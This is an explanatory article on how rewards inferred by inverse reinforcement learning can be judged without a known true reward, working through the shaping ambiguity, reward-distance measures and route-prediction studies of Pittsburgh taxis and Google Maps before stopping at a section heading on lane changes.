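# Judging inferred rewards when no ground-truth reward exists

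## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and why the answer cannot be looked up

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and an IRL method searches for one under which a person's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. This reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error how to act. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for IRL: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is pursuing.

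The demonstrator, the person whose behaviour is used for the inference, may be a pilot, a taxi driver, a doctor or an app user. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes a well-known early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, then used the resulting reward to train the helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Anyone watching can judge whether the helicopter flies well, but the flight recordings don't show whether the inferred reward is what the operator cared about.

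### A driver at a junction

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's decision problem as a Markov decision process. The states are the situations a person can be in, the actions are what she can do in each state, and the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

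Suppose a driver reaches the same junction every morning. The highway leads to the harbour and a side road leads to the market. In both places her trip ends one step later. Over many mornings she takes the highway 73% of the time and the side road 27%.

Someone who always did the single best thing would pick the same road every day, so the model needs room for variation. The assumed link from reward to behaviour is the behavioural model, and the usual one is the softmax choice rule:

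π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action b available there. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and no action has probability zero. The number σ sets how noisy the choices are. When σ is close to zero, the best action is almost certain, and when it is very large, all actions are about equally likely. Doubling every reward and doubling σ changes no probability, so analysts commonly fix σ at 1. The odds between two actions then depend only on the difference in their values. A difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.72 to 1, which is 73% against 27%. The driver therefore behaves as if the highway were worth 1 more than the side road.

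Value includes the future:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the state it leads to, where V is a smoothed version of the value of the best action available in that state. The highway may therefore be worth 1 more because she likes the highway itself or because she likes what comes after it, and most of the difficulty of IRL comes from this ambiguity.

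### Fitting the weights

A city has too many junctions to estimate a separate reward for every turn, so analysts usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_k f_k(s,a). A feature is a measurable property, such as miles of fast road or the number of left turns, and its weight is the reward for one unit of it.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the fitting method that much later work builds on. The method adds up each feature along each recorded path, then averages the totals over the paths. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce those averages, and some make particular paths more likely without any support from the data. The method therefore uses the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours some paths over others only as far as the averages require. When there are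 no chance events, each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so two paths with equal reward are equally likely.

The computer begins with guessed weights. It works backwards from the destinations to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the starting point to find how often the model would visit each state. These visit frequencies give the model's average feature counts. The computer raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher in the demonstrations than in the model, lowers the weight of any feature whose average is lower, and repeats until the averages match. For the driver at the junction, the single feature is "drove on the highway", and a starting weight of 0 gives the model an average of 0.5 against her 0.73. The computer therefore raises the weight, and the averages match when it reaches 1. Matching the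 averages also maximises the likelihood, which means the final weights make the recorded behaviour as probable as the model allows.

Economists had already developed much of this. Their dynamic discrete choice models, which date from the 1980s, infer preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how close the two traditions are. The IRL method closest to these models is maximum causal entropy IRL, a refinement of the 2008 method that counts only the randomness in the person's choices, not the randomness of the world. It has the same softmax probabilities and the same recursion for V as the standard economic model.

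The two fields explain the variation differently. In the economists' account, the driver takes the best road every morning, but which road is best depends partly on things the analyst cannot see, such as a phone call or a bad night's sleep. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the softmax formula follows. In much of the IRL literature, she instead randomises or makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the randomness of their own policy for its own sake. Her record of 73 and 27 is the same under either explanation. The fields also have different aims. Economists mostly want to forecast what people will do after a tax or subsidy changes, while engineers mostly want a machine that can do the task.

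### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose an analyst skips the features and sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the person chose it:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its choice probability, log π(a|s), gives the driver −0.31 for the highway and −1.31 for the side road. The difference is 1, so the softmax rule returns 73% and 27%. The same method works in decision problems of any length. If every future state has value zero, the value of an action is just log π(a|s). The value of the present state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these action values. Those exponentials are the choice probabilities, which sum to one, so the present state also has value zero and the assumption holds throughout. A reward built this way therefore exactly reproduces any policy that gives each action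 some chance, including the policy of a person who decides by rolling loaded dice.

As Rawat and Rust note, this trivial estimate fits observed behaviour perfectly and still differs from the true reward. It only records the log-probability of each action, and it implies that the driver never looks ahead. An algorithm can arrive at it without anyone intending it to. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a straightforward version of their method converges on exactly this reward.

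The log-probability reward belongs to a large family. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced the operation that generates it, potential shaping. In the form that matters for inference from behaviour, it is:

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

h can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each step adds the discounted h of the next state and subtracts the h of the current state. Over a whole trip these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −h of the starting state, which the driver's choices cannot change. Rewards that differ only in this way are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same behaviour in the observed environment.

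Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that under the softmax rule the family is complete, meaning that every reward that yields a given policy is the log-probability reward (multiplied by σ) plus a shaping term. They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. A town with 100 junctions and three exits at each has 300 rewards to find, but the driver's choices supply only 200 independent numbers, because the probabilities at each junction must sum to one. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per junction. Recording her for longer does not help, since even unlimited recordings would reveal only her exact policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same family in a more general setting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result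 to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes.

At the junction, reward A gives 1 for driving on the highway and nothing for anything else. Reward B gives nothing for either road and 1.11 for being at the harbour. The harbour comes one step later, so its reward counts as 0.9 × 1.11, or 1, at the moment of choice. Both rewards make the highway worth 1 more than the side road, and both fit her mornings equally well. Reward B is reward A after shaping, with h equal to −1.11 at the harbour and zero everywhere else. Shaping changes the highway's reward to 1 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0 and the harbour's to 0 + 1.11 = 1.11.

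Suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that the highway leads to the market and the side road to the harbour. Under reward A she still wants the highway and takes it 73% of the time. Under reward B she wants the harbour, so she takes the highway only 27% of the time. Other pairs of weights also fit the original mornings, provided that the weight on the highway plus 0.9 times the weight on the harbour equals 1.

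| Reward for the highway | Reward for the harbour | Highway share before the swap | Highway share after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reward A) | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1.11 (reward B) | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | −1.11 | 73% | 95% |

An analyst could choose weights that give any forecast for the first morning after the swap without worsening the fit.

In practice, the modeller's assumptions determine which reward is inferred. An economist often assumes that one "anchor" action in each state has a known reward. If she sets the reward to zero for taking the side road and for whatever the driver does at the harbour and the market, she gets reward A. Fu and colleagues instead recommend restricting the reward to depend only on the state a person is in, not on what she does there. That rules out a liking for the highway itself, and the fit returns reward B. There are good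 arguments for both restrictions in the right setting. Fu and colleagues prove that theirs recovers the true reward, up to a constant, when that reward depends only on states and the transitions meet certain conditions. But the driver's record cannot show which setting she is in. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but its forecasts for a changed world may fail.

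Ng, Harada and Russell attached the shaping term to the state a person actually reaches, and in that form it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transitions are. The swap does the damage because the analyst has instead written the reward as one number per action, which builds in the old destination. Reward B gives the highway zero because the highway used to lead to the harbour. Recomputing that number for the new map would require knowing h, which the data do not determine.

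The inference still fails if the reward can also depend on the destination. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that such a reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the transitions have changed. She never drove from the highway to the market, so any reward for that trip is consistent with her record.

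IRL is still useful despite this ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues stress is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended application. A company that wants a machine to reproduce the driver's mornings on unchanged roads can use either A or B. Ziebart and colleagues rely on the same fact. They call the recovery of exact weights "ill-posed", but point out that if the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, a model that matches her feature averages does as well as she does, whatever her true weights are. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to use the reward for more than copying behaviour. More data can reduce some of the ambiguity, since Cao and colleagues also prove that watching the same person in sufficiently different environments can narrow the candidates.

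### Scoring against a reward that someone wrote down

Simulations avoid the problem because the researcher chose the reward. In a typical procedure, Fu and colleagues train a simulated expert on a known reward, record its behavior, and compare the reward that the IRL algorithm infers from that behavior with the one they hid from it. Their smallest test had 16 states, four actions, random transitions and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. The algorithm recovered the hidden reward when it was restricted to rewards that depend only on the state. When rewards could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped reward instead, and a policy built on that reward did only slightly better than acting at random when they drew new transitions.

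A larger test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had been running forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs, then retrained it on the inferred reward. When that reward was a function of the state, the ant turned round and crawled, scoring 130. Training on the true reward scored 316, and a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −59. Each score is a total of the hidden true reward, so computing it required knowing that reward.

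Arora and Doshi discuss the weaknesses of several ways to score an inferred reward. The distance between the inferred and true reward functions is misleading by itself, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, while a difference in a few states can change behaviour a great deal. Comparing the policies that result from the two rewards avoids this problem, but it treats all states alike, and one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. A third measure, inverse learning error, is the amount of true reward lost by following the policy derived from the inferred reward.

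Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, fixed the first of these problems. Their distance, EPIC, converts both rewards to a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels, then compares them by correlation, which ignores scale. They proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by acting on the wrong function, even under different transitions, provided the comparison covers the situations the agent encounters. *STARC* (2023) develops a family of such distances with a worst-case guarantee.

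Recent work still tests inferred rewards against known ones. *IR³* (2026), a study of the rewards that shape language models, takes five existing reward models as the ground truth, meaning the rewards that actually produced the behaviour, and measures how closely its method reconstructs each one.

All of these measures except the comparison of policies need the true reward as an input, and for a taxi driver it isn't available. Gleave and colleagues write that comparison with a ground truth is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". They add that people may be unable to introspect on the reward functions involved in more complex tasks, so the driver's own account is evidence about the reward but doesn't settle what it is. As a partial substitute, they suggest inferring the reward by several methods and giving more credence to an answer on which many of them agree. Such agreement is some evidence,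 but methods that share an assumption will also share its errors. For example, ten algorithms given only the feature "drove on the highway" would all return reward A.

The remaining test compares policies. It needs only behaviour, and the log-probability reward passes it perfectly. Gleave and colleagues describe how this test misleads in practice. Suppose a user ranks three places, and the learned reward has her favourite right but the other two in the wrong order. A machine that acts on this reward will go to the right place every day, so observers will see nothing wrong until the favourite closes and the machine goes to the place she likes least.

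### Three things a test might support

Because no single score is available, the exact claim an analyst makes about an inferred reward matters. The weakest is the *prediction claim*, which says that the reward, together with its behavioural model, predicts what people do in the environment where the data came from. This claim is true of both rewards A and B for the driver at the junction.

The *transfer claim* is that the reward also predicts behaviour in changed conditions. The claim must specify the change, because a reward can transfer to one change and fail on another. If a highway toll lowers the driver's reward by 0.5, A and B both predict that the highway's share will fall from 73% to 62%. Their predictions differ only when the roads lead somewhere new. Rawat and Rust cite results of this kind for economic models, where some forecasts about a changed world are the same for every reward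 that fits, and others depend entirely on the assumptions used to choose one.

The *value claim* is that the reward describes what the person values, which goes beyond the other two claims. Mistaken beliefs can produce the same choices as values do. For example, the driver might take the highway because she wrongly believes it is faster. Reward A would then predict her morning choices, perhaps including the one after the swap if she still held that belief, even though she has no liking for the highway.

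A correct reward can also lead to bad predictions if the fitted model contains a wrong assumption, which is called a misspecification. Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations rarely follow the softmax rule, or any other standard rule, exactly. An analyst who had a doctor's aims exactly right would still mispredict her prescriptions if the model assumed she plans an hour ahead when she actually plans days ahead.

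## Taxi drivers and Google Maps: predicting routes held back from training

Researchers test the prediction claim more often than any other. They fit the reward to part of the recorded behaviour and measure how well the fitted model predicts the rest, called the held-out data. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones. Route choice suits this test because GPS records enormous numbers of trips and a computer can compare any two routes on a map.

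Three measures are common. *Exact match* is the share of held-out trips on which the model's best route is exactly the one the driver took. *Overlap* is the share of road that the predicted and real routes have in common, so a prediction that misses one side street still scores high. *Held-out log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the route the driver took, averaged over held-out trips. A perfect score is zero, and worse models score further below it. Some papers report negative log-likelihood instead, for which lower is better.

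The driver at the junction takes the highway on 73% of mornings. A model in which the highway is worth 1 more than the side road and a model in which it is worth 10 more both predict the highway every morning, so both are right 73% of the time. But the second model gives the side road a chance of only about 1 in 22,000, and its average log-likelihood is −2.70, compared with −0.58 for the first. Exact match depends only on which road is worth more, while log-likelihood also depends on how much more. Neither measure can distinguish reward A (she likes the highway) from reward B (she likes the harbour).

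### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their maximum entropy method for this kind of data. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, collecting over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Software fitted the GPS points to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stood still for long enough. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remainder for fitting and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The small training share was enough because the model had few weights to learn. It described a path by 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed band and on each width of road, as well as the number of turns of each kind.

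The model received the start and end of each test trip and returned its most probable route between them. On average that route shared 78.79% of its distance with the real one, and in 52.98% of trips the two routes matched for at least 90% of their length. A baseline that always picked the fastest route, based on the roads' speed categories, scored 72.38% and 43.12%. Two earlier IRL methods scored between the baseline and the model.

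The figure of 78.79% is the average share of distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, though people sometimes misquote it as the share of paths the model predicted correctly. The closest figure to a share of correct paths is 52.98%, the share of trips on which the prediction matched at least 90% of the route. Together, the two figures imply that on the other 47% of trips, the predicted and actual routes shared between 55% and 66% of the distance on average. Much of that overlap arises because two sensible routes between the same places often use the same streets near each end. The gain over the fastest-route baseline, about 6 points of distance and 10 points of matched trips, is a better guide to what the inferred weights contribute.

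Ziebart and colleagues also report log probabilities of −6.85 for their maximum entropy model and −7.91 for an older model, so theirs makes the real routes nearly three times as probable on average. The models differ in how they link reward to behaviour. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same turn, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The older model scores each turn only by the best route beyond it, so it gives the two opening turns half each, and the two routes that share a turn a quarter each. It is unclear whether −6.85 is a held-out score, because the paper's text refers to the training set while the caption of its results table refers to withheld paths.

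In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same drivers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to recommend routes but found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess, so they measured prediction instead. With 80% of the trips for training and extra features for time of day, traffic reports and individual road segments, the model matched 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of trips. They also scored it one turn at a time on 55,725 decisions at junctions, where it was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% for guessing. The turn-by-turn figure is much higher than the figure for whole routes, but errors accumulate over a trip. If they were independent, the model would predict every turn correctly on only about half of trips with ten such decisions.

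They also tested a table of how often drivers had taken each exit from each junction on the way to each part of the city. The logarithms of those frequencies are, in effect, the log-probability reward, which reproduces any behaviour without explaining it. The table predicted whole routes less accurately than the fastest-route rule, matching 62.4% of distance and 30.1% of trips, because most junctions had too few recorded trips towards any given destination. When data are scarce, a held-out test therefore does reject a model that only records frequencies, because such a model cannot generalise to unrecorded trips as a few weights on road types and turns can.

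However, no single reward could have scored 100%. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places. No more than eight chose the same route, whatever the time of day or weather.

### Half the world's trips, turn for turn

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a road network with hundreds of millions of states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They used two weeks of de-identified trips by Google Maps users. They filtered out trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length, then split the rest by date into training and evaluation halves. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

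The baseline was Google's own score for each road, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, its best route matched the driver's exactly on 42.83% of trips. The inferred reward raised that to 49.58%, while choosing the fastest route scored 38.91%. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, the company's announcement of the work, Barnes (2023) reports a 15.9% gain relative to the baseline. In absolute terms, the reward matched about 7 more trips in every hundred, and the predicted route still differed from the driver's on about half of all trips. The 24.1% gain he reports for scooters and motorcycles comes from a smaller group of test cities, since two-wheeler data do not exist worldwide.

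Overlap rose from 0.691 to 0.721. These figures aren't directly comparable with the taxi model's 79%, because Barnes and colleagues calculate overlap differently, dividing the segments that appear in both routes by the segments that appear in either. If two routes of 100 equal segments share 80, this measure gives 80/120, or 0.67, while the Pittsburgh measure gives 80%.

The conclusions that the scores support depend on which data the analyst held back. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that random splits of trips are often inadequate, because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both the training and test data. Splitting a single fortnight by date has the same weakness, since someone who drives to work every day will appear in both halves. Google's result therefore supports a claim about predicting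 routes for the same population of drivers, on the same roads, within days of the training data.

Researchers can hold back whole destinations or drivers instead of individual trips. Tran and colleagues describe a study of Shanghai taxis that predicted routes to destinations absent from the training data, though they add that this doesn't show the reward would still work in another city or after a change in public policy. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) holds back pairs of drivers. The researchers refitted the reward ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten pairs and predicting that pair's choices. This tests whether the weights describe drivers in general or only the drivers in the sample.

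Google's model divides the world into regions and fits a separate reward in each. To test the rewards on places held back from training, Barnes and colleagues tried each region's reward in the others, and accuracy fell. They conclude that each reward had captured local preferences, which may well be right. But the same drop would occur if drivers everywhere wanted the same things and the maps differed. For example, "unpaved" might cover a smooth gravel road in one country and a rutted track in another. A weight on "unpaved" fitted in the first country would then be wrong in the second.

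### When the measures disagree

Barnes and colleagues compared several kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas before they trained the world model. The linear reward is a weighted sum of road features, like the taxi model's. The per-segment reward gives each piece of road its own number, 360 million numbers in the worldwide version, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. A neural network can combine features in more complicated ways. Under maximum entropy fitting, the results for cars were:

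| Reward | Exact match | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 0.694 | 4.4 |
| Per-segment | 49.2% | 0.709 | 26.7 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 0.686 | 3.7 |
| Neural network plus per-segment | 50.1% | 0.706 | 2.9 |

The per-segment reward beats the linear reward by four points on exact match but has a far worse likelihood. If the likelihoods are averages per trip in natural logarithms, as is usual, the linear reward assigned the driven route a probability of about 1 in 85, and the per-segment reward about 1 in 400 billion. The neural network beats the linear reward on exact match and likelihood but does worse on overlap.

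The explanation is probably the same as in the junction example, where a tenfold error in the size of a preference left exact match unchanged. The per-segment reward starts from Google's hand-tuned costs and corrects individual roads. These corrections can rank the right route first, but they can't easily scale all costs together, which is necessary for the model's probabilities to match how much drivers' choices vary. Adding a neural network, which can adjust costs everywhere, gives the best likelihood in the table, which is consistent with this explanation.

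Google had good reason to care most about exact match, because the app displays the single best route rather than one drawn at random. Someone who wants to warn drivers about an accident needs the probability that each of them will pass it, which the per-segment reward alone would not provide. It would also be unsafe to read the reward's values as strengths of preference, such as how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid a left turn.

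Held-out scores also influenced the choice of behavioural model. The method that Google adopted applies the softmax rule to the first few steps and assumes that the driver follows the single best route after that. It performed best with ten steps. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many nearby options and approximating what lies further off. The evidence for this is thin, since with the most flexible reward the method matched 50.30% of trips, against 50.07% for ordinary maximum entropy (p = 0.051 on 360,000 test trips). Two different assumptions about how drivers plan therefore predict almost equally well, and they lead to different rewards.

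### The gate in Nottingham

Google's map marked a road in Nottingham as private property because of a large gate across it. The gate is almost never closed and drivers use the road regularly, but the baseline penalized it heavily and sent people on a long, narrow detour. The fitted model gave the gated segment what Barnes calls a large positive reward, and the app then recommended the road.

The study does not allow the reward for any road to rise above zero, so the positive number in Nottingham is presumably a correction that the model adds to the baseline reward, not a sign that drivers like gates. Suppose the private-property penalty gave the segment a baseline reward of −10, equivalent to ten minutes of driving, while drivers treated it as one minute. The model would learn a correction of +9. The total, −1, would be a fair measure of how drivers treat the road, but the +9 would come from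 a mistake in Google's map.

In another example, from Spokane, Washington, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts block it, and the model learned a large negative reward for that segment. In Syracuse, New York, a gate sometimes closes, so the reward there reflects both drivers' preferences and how often they find the road open. Barnes and colleagues picked both examples by looking for the largest per-segment rewards in each region. The most extreme rewards, which someone looking for strong preferences would examine first, turned out to come from errors in the data.

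A held-out test cannot catch this because the map is equally wrong in the training and evaluation trips, so a reward that absorbs the error scores better for doing so. If an engineer later corrected the map in Nottingham but kept the old rewards, the +9 would remain with no penalty to cancel, and the road would look far too attractive.

A flexible reward can absorb more than map errors. Tran and colleagues describe a parent who takes a child to school, then drives to work by a route that avoids a tolled road. The parent may dislike the toll, but the detour could also come from the school's deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS trace or congestion caused by other people. An unrestricted reward can absorb all of these. Tran and colleagues recommend representing each fact in the appropriate part of the model. A road that doesn't connect or is legally closed,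 for example, should be removed from the available actions, because a finite penalty would wrongly leave it as an option. The side-by-side navigation study took a similar precaution. Each driver was keeping pace with a partner, and the researchers calculated the features from the partner's actual path rather than a predicted one, so that the weights would not absorb prediction errors.

### Trips made with the app running

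Google collected the trips while its app was giving drivers directions, so a recorded route may reflect the driver's preference, the app's advice or both.

Suppose the driver at the junction had an app that recommended the highway every morning, and she automatically followed the recommendation on half of all mornings. Over 100 mornings, that accounts for 50 of her 73 highway trips. On the other 50 mornings she chose for herself, taking the highway 23 times and the side road 27 times, so she slightly prefers the side road. An IRL method with no data about the app would still infer that the highway is worth 1 more to her, and it would predict held-out mornings very well as long as the app kept recommending the highway. If the app switched its recommendation to the side road, she would take the highway on 23% of mornings, but the model would still predict 73%.

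Barnes and colleagues do not report how often drivers followed the suggested route, so it is unknown how much of this happened in the Google study. Tran and colleagues list as a limitation that the platform selects the routes in the data, which may not reveal what the population prefers. Research on compliance suggests that the problem is worst where drivers know the area least. *Driving with Guidance* (2023) cites earlier findings that people use navigation often in unfamiliar places and only moderately in places they know, and that they follow its advice less as they get to know an area. Trips with the app running would then over-represent journeys on which drivers had the fewest route preferences of their own.

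The baseline matched 43% of trips, which is evidence against the worst case, because it would have matched nearly all of them if every driver had followed an app that used the baseline costs. But the baseline used static travel times estimated from past traffic, so a driver whose app routed her around a traffic jam that morning would have departed from the baseline while following the app exactly. Without a record of what the app recommended on each trip, nobody can distinguish her from a driver who ignored it.

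Such a record would help on only some trips. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evacuation planner that must learn to what extent people follow its guidance. In its model, each traveller takes either the recommended route or a habitual one, so the planner learns about compliance only when the two differ. Even a clear departure from the advice can have different causes. *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (2024) gives the example of a user who left the recommended route for a scenic riverbank road, but it also lists missing road data and traffic incidents among the reasons people leave the route.

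Better evidence would come from varying the advice deliberately, which Google has done. According to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), its researchers used Maps to reroute a small share of drivers in ten US cities, in an experiment published in June 2026. If an app gives comparable drivers different recommendations at random, the difference between the routes they take measures the effect of the advice. An IRL method that did not account for such an experiment would wrongly infer from the trips that drivers were willingly taking longer roads.

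Another option is to collect data without the app. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil, that detect the number plates of passing cars. The sample therefore doesn't depend on app use, although some of the drivers will still have been following an app's directions. The data are less detailed, because a car may travel several kilometres between sensors.

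Mehta (2026), in *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini*, reports that Waze, a navigation app that Google also runs, began to tailor its recommendations to each user's driving habits in July 2026. Whatever method Waze uses, an app that learns from a person's habits and then advises that person will increasingly learn from trips that its own advice has influenced.

### Whether route advice needs more than prediction

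A defender of the Google work can accept all of this and reply that the company set out to suggest good routes rather than to discover what drivers value. Nottingham's drivers got a shorter trip regardless of what the +9 meant. Tran and colleagues write that a model with no reward at all may be sufficient if the only task is to predict the next stretch of road in a stable environment. Such a model would copy behaviour directly and be restricted to turns that exist.

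Google still had a practical reason to infer a reward. The best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a stored policy needs a separate entry for every combination of junction, turn and destination. A reward needs only one number per turn, which stays the same for every destination. Google can calculate and store these numbers once, then use a fast search program to find the best route for each request. The reward is a compact way to store predictions, and it can serve that purpose even if it doesn't describe anyone's values.

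Potential shaping is also harmless for this purpose. Route planning normally uses no discounting, so shaping changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. This is still true if a road closes, because the closure removes some routes without changing the totals of the others. Google therefore doesn't have to decide which of the equivalent rewards is the true one.

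The defence is weaker where drivers choose badly, because a model that predicts a mistake will also recommend it. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites a study of 2,517 trips by 102 drivers in which only 35% followed the fastest route, as defined by a commercial route planner. Presumably some drivers preferred another road and others did not know the fastest one. Ziebart and colleagues reduced this problem by learning from taxi drivers, whom they treated as experts and expected to choose more efficient routes than ordinary drivers. Google's model learned from everyone who used the app. Barnes and colleagues tried to filter out poor routes, but they concede that the model will still have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

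Once drivers can see the suggested route, exact match is a poor guide to whether the suggestion is good, because a driver who follows a bad one also counts as a match. A live experiment can instead give randomly chosen users routes from the new reward and compare their travel times or complaints with those of users on the old one. Barnes mentions such experiments and describes "intuitive wins" for users, but gives no figures.

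## Lane changes on German motorways: simulating the fitted driver

A held-out test of route choice gives the model the true start and end of every trip, and a turn-by-turn test returns it to the driver's real route after each mistake. A harder test lets the fitted model act without correction. If a simulated car drifts slightly to the left, its next decision starts from a position the real driver may never have been in.

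In a predictive simulation check, an analyst fits the reward, puts a simulated driver (an agent) in a real starting situation and lets it choose actions until the recording would have ended. She then compares the agent with people on a feature of behaviour that the fitting did not target, such as how often cars crash. Maximum entropy fitting already matches the average counts of the features it targets, so comparing those would only show whether the optimisation had converged.

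The driver at the junction used the highway on 73 of 100 mornings. The fitted model takes the highway with probability 0.73 each day, so its simulated records also contain about 73 highway mornings. But suppose she kept to one road for about eight mornings at a time, and so repeated the previous morning's choice 88 times out of 99. The model chooses independently each morning, so it repeats the previous choice only about 60 times. The model is missing something, perhaps a habit or roadworks that last for days.

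Even if a model had passed the test on every feature, that would have supported only the prediction claim, because rewards A and B would produce the same simulated mornings.

### Including uncertainty about the weights

The Bayesian version, called a posterior predictive check, does not rely on a single set of weights θ. It uses the posterior distribution p(θ|y), which gives the plausibility of each set of weights after the analyst has seen the behaviour y. Simulated behaviour y_rep then has the distribution

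p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

In practice, the computer draws weights from the posterior, simulates a data set as large as the real one, calculates the chosen feature T, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a tail probability:

p = P(T(y_rep, θ) ≥ T(y, θ) | y)

The value p is the share of simulated data sets in which the feature T is at least as large as in the real one. T may depend on the weights as well as the data, for instance if it measures how far behaviour is from what those weights predict. For the junction driver, let T be the number of repeated mornings. Fewer than one simulated record in a thousand has 88 or more, even allowing for uncertainty about the 73%. If T is instead the number of highway mornings, p is close to one half and the model looks fine. A value near 1 is as bad a sign as a value near 0, because almost every simulation then exceeds the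 real figure.

*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) warns against reading the tail probability as the probability that the model is right. The tail probability also tends to lie near one half, because the same data are used to fit and test the model. The check is therefore lenient, and *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that it will usually reject a correct model less often than its nominal error rate suggests. A bad result should therefore count against the model more than it appears to, while a good result offers less support than it seems to. Most statisticians who use these checks already assume that the model is wrong somewhere. Their goal, according to *Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023), is to understand in which ways the model fails to fit.

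The answer depends heavily on T, which *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values* (2023) says reflects the aspects of the data that the model must describe well. Choosing T therefore commits the analyst to a view of what the model is for, and a pass is no evidence that the model describes the aspects she left out.

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) compared eight simulated driver models, none of which used IRL, with real motorway traffic on four features: speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. Their score measures how far the simulated distribution of each feature lies from the human one, with zero for a perfect match. A neural network that copied drivers' actions had the best average score, 0.03, but a crash rate of 63%. Cars that accelerated and swerved at random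 scored 0.05 and had a crash rate of 91%, while a traditional rule-based model that never crashed scored 0.23. Ranking the models by those four distributions alone would therefore put the random cars above the rule-based model.

### Replaying 3,279 lane changes

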